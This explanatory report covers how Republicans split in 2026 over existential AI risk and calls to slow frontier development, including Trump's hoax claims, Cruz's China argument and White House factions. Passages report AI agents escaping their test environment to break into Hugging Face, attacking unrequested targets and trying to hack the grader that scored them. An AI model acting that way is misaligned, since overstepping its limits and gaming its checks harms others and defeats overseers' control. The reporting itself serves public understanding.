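# How Republicans divide over existential risk from AI: the Trump administration, Ted Cruz and the race with China

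## What the disagreement is about and who takes part

In September 2026, several people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publicly warned that such systems might kill everyone, and leaders at four of the largest AI companies asked for development to slow down. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so the request was mostly addressed to them, and they disagreed about it. President Donald Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas accepted that the danger might be real but thought losing the technological lead to China would be worse. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and some other Republicans wanted binding federal rules.

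Politicians on all sides tend to conflate whether AI threatens humanity with whether government should slow or regulate it. A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other.

### Kinds of risk

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, AI systems that nobody can switch off could kill everyone, or people could survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seems to have had this broader definition in mind in a September post. Wolfe gave no probability for "literal extinction" but still saw a number of ways AI could go badly for humanity. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a collection of warnings from AI researchers, includes the post.

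A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass harm short of extinction, such as an engineered disease that kills a million people. Most bills in Congress use this term, each with its own threshold for how much harm counts. A senator can therefore vote for a bill on catastrophic risk without having a view on extinction.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The Trump administration, however, uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so a White House document with that phrase in its title may well be about ordinary AI products. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that makes one.

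AI can cause harm in two ways. *Misuse* means that people or states use a working AI system to do harm, as when a terrorist gets a model's help with a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Something like this happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The distinction matters for any argument about China because an American lead offers some protection against a hostile state that misuses AI but does not, by itself, protect against an American system that its own makers cannot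 stop.

### The warnings of September 2026

Alarm inside the companies was already months old. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, counted about 1,337 signatures on a July letter from AI company employees. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.)

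None of this reached a wide public until Tuesday, September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Coxon added that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers put things more mildly to the press than they do in private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes a passage in which Coxon expected superhuman AI before long, able to break into any computer system, transform whole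 fields of work almost at once and gain "real power and resources" of its own.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it fake. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported Coxon's view that preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

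Many people suspected a marketing stunt, since warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful. Coxon, at least, had little to gain from one. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). By the time of that report, his resignation post had more than 115 million views.

The resignation probably became a political event because of a reply from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads its alignment science. Hubinger wrote: "Jacob is correct here, we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, a longer horizon than Coxon's. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's fear a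 common sentiment among peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said much the same about researchers there. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

These replies are good evidence for what Coxon said about the beliefs of people in the labs. They are weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct, because the 10% is a judgment by people who know the systems well, not a figure derived from a model or a record of past cases. Computer security specialists took the summer's incidents differently. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they thought the events already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

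### The call to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of some 3,800 words arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that he had come round to this view because AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, and because he feared that this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

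The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Within 6 to 12 months, Amodei warned, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast of a catastrophic loss of control is much milder than Coxon's, although Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful.

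Calls for a pause had circulated since 2023, but Amodei argued that the models of that time were too weak to learn from. Studying alignment on them, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

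The plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, since antitrust law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
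3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Amodei did not ask for a halt to training, and accepted a limit that later became central to the Republican argument. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. That same week, Cruz put the American lead at about six months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. If Cruz's figure is right, the plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead.

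According to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, rivals who seldom agree backed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details still needed work. None of the three endorsed a particular speed, and Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether the four, including Dario, meant the same thing by "slow".

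Critics distrusted the companies' motives, which can be a reason for less regulation or for more. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, dared the companies to slow down by themselves. If they did not, he said, their call was a bid for *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that leading firms shape to burden their rivals. His challenge has some force against Amodei's first step, which a company can take alone, but less against the second, which no company can take alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also pointed to Anthropic's interests, since it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf agreed that unchecked competition was likely to produce the worst outcomes, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

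In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, tests and audits of models, outside evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent complete recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. Amodei again rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

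### The offices that decide

A handful of people, nearly all of them Republicans in 2026, can block a law of that kind. The president can veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) expected Trump's veto to be an obstacle to any meaningful regulation, whichever party won Congress in November.

A president can also act alone through executive orders, which direct how federal agencies use the powers they already have by law. Presidents can issue and revoke these orders quickly. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that Trump revoked a directive on AI oversight by his predecessor, Joe Biden, soon after taking office in January 2025. In June 2026 the administration used existing law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because it feared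 that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar pointed out that it had to rely on export-control law because the country has no safety law written for AI.

John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, decides which bills come to the Senate floor. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the Republican majority cannot pass them alone. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, similarly controls the House's calendar and can call members back from a recess. On September 13 Johnson said he would do that for a vote on AI "if we had the solution". He rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs.

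Cruz holds a less visible but very important post as chair of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles much of the legislation on technology. He will hold it until the new Congress begins in January 2027. A committee chair chooses the subjects of hearings and decides which bills the committee takes up. If Cruz dislikes an AI bill that falls to his committee, it may never reach Thune.

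### Where Trump, Cruz and Hawley stand

The table gives the positions of the three men as they stood when the warnings came out.

| | Is the risk to humanity real? | Should government slow or regulate AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | No; a hoax | No; existing powers are enough, and the United States must stay ahead |
| Ted Cruz | It may be | Not in any way that lets China take the lead, though some "balance" is needed |
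| Josh Hawley | Serious enough to investigate | Yes, through binding federal rules |

Trump and Cruz disagree about whether the risk is real but favor similar policies. Cruz acknowledged the danger, saying in an interview reported in *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* (Kovacic Gonzalez, 2026) that there would be killer robots and that he preferred American ones to Chinese ones. He argued that if the government simply shut the American industry down, China would catch up within six months and go on to build a large lead. Trump started from the opposite premise. In a post reproduced in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026), he wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies" and that "Whoever wins AI — wins!"

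Hawley differs from both men on policy. He was investigating AI's "existential risk", according to Basu, and has sponsored a bill that would put binding rules on developers.

The question of whether government should "slow or regulate" AI covers very different measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a much narrower plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, which would not necessarily slow them down much. Cruz's reply about shutting the industry down addresses Sanders's proposal but hardly addresses a duty to test and report.

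Cruz also has more to prove than Trump does. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary needs no special reason to keep building, but Cruz thinks it may be real, so he has to show that slowing down would be even more dangerous. His case for that depends almost entirely on China.

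## The Trump administration's position: from dismissing the risk to calling it manageable

The Trump administration settled its AI policy well before the warnings of September 2026. It wanted American companies to build quickly, under few federal rules, and stay ahead of China. That policy hardly changed in the autumn, but the president's view of the danger itself is harder to determine because his answers varied a good deal.

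### The documents of 2025

Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, with the stated aim of enhancing "America's global AI dominance". He told officials to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of this aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

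Vice President JD Vance put the policy more bluntly at an international AI summit in Paris that February: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said governments should not abandon all safety concerns but should concentrate on the opportunity. He also suggested that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The administration was therefore already raising the charge of regulatory capture 19 months before Amodei's essay.

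*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contains more than 90 proposed actions, most of them about removing rules, building data centers and selling American AI abroad. It also has more on safety than its reputation suggests. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and on how to control AI systems and make them robust. It calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers, and for agencies to prepare for AI incidents.

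Most of these measures address misuse. The plan does not discuss human extinction, and it says unpredictable models are a problem because the military and others cannot rely on them when lives are at stake. CAISI was to do its evaluations in partnership with developers, so a company that declined to take part would not have broken any law.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI only a month earlier, promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In May 2026, less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. The main development in between was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws in software that officials feared what attackers might do with it. Tech Brew observed that much of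 what the White House was now considering, including safety evaluations and reports on risky models, came from the Biden-era rules that Trump had thrown out.

Trump nearly approved a formal version of this that month. He had invited technology executives to the White House on May 21 to watch him sign an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. He canceled the ceremony while some of them were still on their way. "We're leading China. We're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 he signed a scaled-back order, and a national security memorandum followed on June 6. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described the two documents as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which companies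 had faced relatively few restrictions.

### Trump's statements, from spring to November

Trump sometimes acknowledged that AI carries risks. In April he spoke in favor of a kill switch for AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote about the remark. In a June interview with Axios (2026), he said the good in AI far outweighed the bad and promised, "We are going to find the bad and we're going to stop it."

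The break-in at Hugging Face did not change Trump's position. The company counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13. When reporters in the Oval Office asked Trump about AI controls later that month, he said he knew many of the people who build AI and added, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here," according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026).

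On September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump said that there would always be a way to stop a robot. This remark is his closest to an argument about loss of control, but it is weak as it stands. A robot is one machine in one place, whereas the swarm that Amodei described two days later would run on many hijacked computers at once, so unplugging one of them would not stop it. The July agents had already escaped their test environment.

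Speaking in Ireland on Sunday, September 13, Trump attributed the warnings to "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". In the same remarks he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu found it unclear whom Trump meant by "negative forces", since the heads of the leading American labs were by then calling for a slowdown.

The next day, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI conquering the world, "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also told a conference in Los Angeles, during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, that the "robots are not going to be taking over the world." In another post, referring to himself, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

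Trump also wrote of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Data centers were by then unpopular in many of the places that had them, and his posts treat local opposition to them and researchers' fear of extinction as a single attack. Edelson reproduced another post, in which Trump attributed the attack to the size of the American lead and begged people not to "kill the Golden Goose".

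In the same posts that call the danger a hoax, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and gave Amodei as the example. He was probably referring to the June ban on two Anthropic models. If so, he took credit for acting against a risk from AI before it had done any harm. The two claims are consistent only if the hoax is extinction and the "things" are cyberattacks, but his phrase "all other things bad" covers both.

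In late September he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position.

By November Trump's tone had softened. Early that month, under a headline about risks that "can be managed", Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. By then he had a voluntary accord with the companies and a new task force on AI. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully and added, according to Bloomberg, that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

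Trump moved from denying that there was any risk to manage to accepting that there was some, but he did not go as far as calling it existential. "Bad elements" could mean hackers, faulty products or a system that its makers cannot stop, and he did not specify. He had already promised in June to find "the bad", so his November position looks more like a return to what he had been saying before the labs asked him to slow them down than a new view.

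His view of what government should do changed much less. He opposed binding federal rules in May, September and November. In November he supported guardrails on the condition that China not get ahead, which was also the concern he cited when he called off the May order.

### Do the warnings serve the leading companies?

David Sacks, who left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March 2026 but kept advising him from outside, made the administration's case in more detail than Trump did. His main charge is regulatory capture. Obeying a safety law costs money, and some of the costs, such as lawyers and reports, are about the same for a small company as for a large one. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford them more easily than a new rival can, so they would gain from such a law and have a reason to exaggerate the danger it addresses.

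In his September 13 post, Sacks argued that AI companies also wanted to slow down to avoid lawsuits, since a company whose model enables a truly damaging cyberattack would face huge product liability claims. Garekar quoted him telling the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Vance also said he was suspicious of why AI firms suddenly wanted the government to restrain them.

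A motive for giving a warning is a good reason to check it, but does not show that the warning is false. Companies that sell smoke detectors profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The capture argument is therefore much more relevant to who should write the rules than to whether AI is dangerous, and people who want regulation can accept it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for claiming that no regulation was needed, but also did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

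Trump's argument weakens Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would, if strongly implemented, "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks fears that the rules would entrench these companies, but the same rules can hardly do both. If Trump is right that they would bankrupt the companies, then the request for regulation is evidence that the companies are sincere.

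The companies disagree about regulation, as Sacks's theory would partly predict. Amodei and Altman wanted more of it. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta largely dismissed talk of existential risk, and Huang wanted no new AI laws at all, according to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. Meta trails the leaders in AI and might well suffer from rules that favored them. But the opponents of regulation have interests too, since a slower race would probably mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia. Zuckerberg also drafted the accord that came out of the White House lunch on September 29, and Huang helped persuade the labs to accept it. The accord is weak, and writing it for his own industry was at least as much a capture of policy as lobbying for a strict law would have been.

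How well the charge of regulatory capture fits a proposal depends on whom the proposal binds. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. That burden would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI but not on a start-up, unless it grew large. Sacks also dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to a December report by Axios. The objection is weak against most of that plan, such as the audits and the evaluators placed inside companies, because those burdens would also fall on large developers. It is stronger against the speed limit, because a limit that binds every company equally also tends to keep them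 in their present order, and Anthropic was at or near the front.

### Can the companies slow themselves down?

Sacks promised to support the companies if they accepted his dare. He wrote that slowing down would be responsible if their unreleased models were that frightening, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Speaker Mike Johnson took up the point on September 15: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

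This is a fair test of sincerity, and companies can pass it to some extent. OpenAI did pause part of its work after the Hugging Face break-in. But a company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals that do not, while the danger from the rivals' models remains. Each company may therefore prefer that all of them slow down and still have good reason not to go first. Amodei gave much the same reply when he wrote that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Someone who believed the warnings completely could act exactly as the labs did, so the labs' failure to stop does not show much about what they believe.

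Product liability, which Sacks raised as a hidden motive, might also partly substitute for a law, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will take more care. This works only for damage that the company can afford. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs the owners nothing extra, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability is therefore a reasonable way to deal with ordinary cyberattacks, but it does little about the risk that Coxon and Evan Hubinger had in mind.

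The argument also conflicts with the administration's other main claim. Johnson went on to say that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". But the edge would shrink just as fast if all the leading American labs slowed down voluntarily, as he had just invited them to do. Someone who thinks any slowdown would be a disaster for the country should want to prevent a voluntary one too. Johnson could answer that a voluntary slowdown is easier to reverse, since companies can speed up again without waiting for Congress. He may also have assumed that the labs would not slow down.

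### Are existing powers enough?

Trump's claim that the government already has enough power over the companies is the most practical of the three arguments. In early September, Sacks made a similar point at a meeting in North Carolina to ministers of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

Critics usually reply that such laws act only after harm. That is true of most criminal law and of lawsuits, but the June ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came before any harm. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which came out in stages instead. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Lutnick let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again once he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". None of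 these steps needed a new law, and they took days or weeks, while a bill might have taken years.

Still, the June episode does not show that existing powers are enough. The export-control law behind the ban is meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and it applied to these models only because of who might get access to them. That rationale does not cover a model that stays inside the company. The July break-in began in a closed testing environment, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. Officials can also act early only on what they know. OpenAI announced the break-in roughly a week after the hacking had ended, and developers were sharing their models with CAISI voluntarily.

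Companies disliked the method as well. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. When officials have broad discretion instead of written rules, a company may not know in advance what it must do, and may learn just before a release that it cannot go ahead.

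Sacks himself was uneasy about the June restrictions. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he recalled Trump's strategy of winning the race through innovation and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." It is hard to argue both that existing powers make new rules unnecessary and that the government should not use those powers. Sacks could say that he wants them kept for clear breaches of the law, but then the government would mostly use them after harm had occurred, as his critics say.

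### The division inside the White House

Some of Trump's own officials doubted that the existing arrangements were enough. Much of the mid-September coverage of these doubts came through Raw Story, a liberal news site that often condenses other outlets' reporting. It published three pieces within four days. *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) condensed a report from The Atlantic. *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) condensed one from The Wall Street Journal, which also ran in full as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) condensed one from The New York Times.

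The table sets out where these and other reports place the main figures.

| Person | Reported position | What is on the record | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles, then chief of staff | Open to regulation | Little | That she pushed Trump to sign the June order and met other officials almost daily about safeguards |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Open to regulation | Public remarks in October for "safe" development | That he feared AI-enabled attacks on the banking system and pressed for faster action |
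| Howard Lutnick, Commerce secretary | Wants Washington to stay out of the way | His 2025 remarks against safety standards; his part in the June restrictions | How he argues in private |
| David Sacks, outside adviser | Against new rules and a new regulator | His posts and his G20 speech | That he talked Trump out of the May order |
| JD Vance, vice president | Suspicious of the companies' motives | His Paris speech and his remarks in September | That he took part in studying attacks on power grids and water systems |

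Lutnick fits poorly in his column because he reportedly wanted Washington to stay out of the way, yet he also ran the department that restricted Anthropic's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth belongs on neither side. He cut ties with Anthropic because it would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, a dispute over how the military may use AI.

The division was at least four months old by September. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow pace of AI policy even before Trump shelved the May order, and that he thought a White House cyber official was moving too slowly. On the other side, one unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see why the Treasury was involved at all. After the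 order collapsed, two senior officials anonymously described three camps in the West Wing to Politico, one of which favored lighter regulation to help the industry compete with China, as TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relayed.

A separate rivalry was more about who controlled the policy than about its content. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy competing to set the agenda. Commerce had most of the legal powers, and a source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers". According to Curi, the administration was still debating a regulatory body for AI modeled on FINRA, the industry-run organization that polices American stockbrokers. This was less than two weeks before Trump wrote that a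 strong president was the only guardrail AI needed.

The White House denied all of this. A spokesperson called Curi's account "fake news", and in May another statement, printed in The Daily Beast, described the president's team as "united in executing his bold agenda".

Several outlets with different sources reported the same basic split, with Wiles and Bessent on the same side each time, so the split itself is fairly credible. The details are less certain, and some conflict. In Raw Story's version of the Times report, the May order would have "forced" new systems through government safety checks, whereas Fortune and Axios both described a voluntary program. Raw Story also said that no single official was in charge of AI policy, while The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Wiles the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" over the preceding eight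 months. Perhaps she coordinated the work without a formal mandate.

According to insiders who spoke to the Times, Trump's combative tone had less to do with safety than with the economy. He feared that any pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy, and Zuckerberg and Huang told him directly that losing ground to China mattered more than safeguards at home. Only unnamed sources describe his private fears, but the "Golden Goose" post suggests the same concern.

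The worried officials do not seem to have feared extinction. The dangers in these reports are cyberattacks on banks and power grids, biological weapons and interference with military systems. Nearly all are cases of misuse that would be catastrophic rather than existential. The partial exception is the July break-in, which reportedly made officials more afraid of models operating outside human control. Officials disagreed mainly about what government should do. An official could side with Bessent on testing models and still agree with Trump that robots were not about to take over the world.

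Bessent came close to saying so in public. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that in early October he criticized "alarmism" about AI but also wanted safe development and more cooperation with China. By mid-November he was criticizing Lutnick's department over chip exports to China, which made at least one part of the division public. Asked about that dispute, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides of it", according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). Wiles, who had done most to hold the policy together, has since left as chief of staff.

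## Ted Cruz's position: the risk may be real, but losing to China would be worse

Ted Cruz opposed AI regulation for years before he said that AI might be dangerous. In 2016 he held what he describes as the first congressional hearing on AI, and he says he has warned ever since against giving up the lead to China. His statements about the risk to humanity have changed considerably since then, but he has said much the same about China throughout.

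### The early remarks, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, he submitted a statement to a hearing on AI transparency. "To me, the biggest existential risk we face is ourselves," he wrote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz*. By "ourselves" he meant Congress, which he thought understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good. He complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI that builds weapons of mass destruction or becomes sentient and destroys humans, and wrote that AI is "computer code developed by humans" and "not a murderous robot."

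Cruz gave two reasons for this confidence. The first was that people decide where and how to use AI, so existing laws, such as those on credit reporting and discrimination, already cover much of what could go wrong. The second was that people had panicked about automobiles, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, and then adapted each time.

The first reason holds only if people stay in control of the system, which researchers who fear loss of control doubt. That control was easier to assume in 2023, when most AI products only answered questions, than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As for the history, cars were dangerous, and societies adapted to them partly through regulations that required driving licenses, seat belts and crash tests.

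In 2023, Cruz listed misinformation, discrimination and security as real challenges but had "a hard time viewing them as existential risks, or even worthy of new regulation". Few people would call misinformation an existential risk anyway, and Cruz answered the fear of extinction itself mostly with ridicule.

In late July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee met to vote on a batch of AI bills, and Cruz told his colleagues that the existential dangers were "all theoretical", because "we've never actually seen such damage from AI". The committee's *Sen. Cruz* release of that month reproduces his remarks, in which he also described how he thought regulatory capture works. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their inventions and ask the government to save them from themselves. They place former employees in the executive branch and in Congress to write the rules, and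 then they applaud the new bureaucracy. He argued that this protects large companies from competition while innovation moves to China. David Sacks made much the same charge two years later.

"Theoretical" is a more careful word than "fearmongering", since a theoretical danger can become an actual one. But the lack of past damage is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody could observe an extinction and then legislate. It is better evidence about smaller failures, which happen in public and might give some warning of larger ones.

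Cruz wanted Congress to pass only "incremental and targeted" laws against harms it could already see. His model was the Take It Down Act, which he wrote with Amy Klobuchar and which became law in 2025. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including fake ones made with AI.

### The conversation with Elon Musk

In March 2025, Cruz recorded an episode of his podcast, *Verdict*, with Musk at the White House. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him* (2026) recounts their exchange in detail. Cruz asked whether "Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was real, and how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. "20% likely," Musk answered. "Maybe 10%." He thought it could happen within five to ten years, and Cruz responded, "Holy crap."

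Musk then put the same estimate positively, calling the glass 80 to 90% full because he thought "extreme prosperity for all" was about 80% likely. The next remark became the best-known summary of Cruz's position: the United States is in a race with China, and if there are going to be killer robots, it is better for them to be American than Chinese.

Creepy Catalog attributes that remark to Musk, but it was almost certainly Cruz's. PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, part of an index of automatic transcripts of politicians' videos, lists it under Cruz's name. The label alone is not conclusive because the transcript runs the speakers together, but the speaker goes straight on to ask, "Is America winning right now?", a question a host would ask a guest. Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, a summer 2025 article, also names Cruz as the speaker, and Cruz used almost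 the same words in a September 2026 interview.

The reporter inferred from the joke that Cruz thought a 10 to 20% chance of annihilation was worth accepting to beat China. Cruz may think so, but he did not compare the two dangers. He reacted to the number with alarm and then changed the subject to the race.

His preference makes sense if the danger is misuse, because it then matters whose army has the robots, but it makes much less sense if the danger is loss of control. Cruz seemed to raise that second danger when he asked Musk about robots that annihilate humanity.

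Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI, told the same reporter that Cruz thinks no option is perfect but the country has to beat China. Steinhauser added that if either country develops something that leads to catastrophe, "we're in the same boat". This shared risk could be a reason to race, because American restraint would not protect Americans from a Chinese accident, but it is at least as good a reason to want both countries to slow down.

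### What Cruz thinks China would do with the lead

Cruz usually describes the future of AI as a contest with one winner. In a clip from late 2025 that PolitiQuote transcribed, he mentioned his two teenage daughters and called cell phones "a portal to every evil force in the world". He seemed to sympathize somewhat with people who would rather do without such technology, but said we do not live in that world. He went on, "We have a binary choice. Does America win it or does China win it?"

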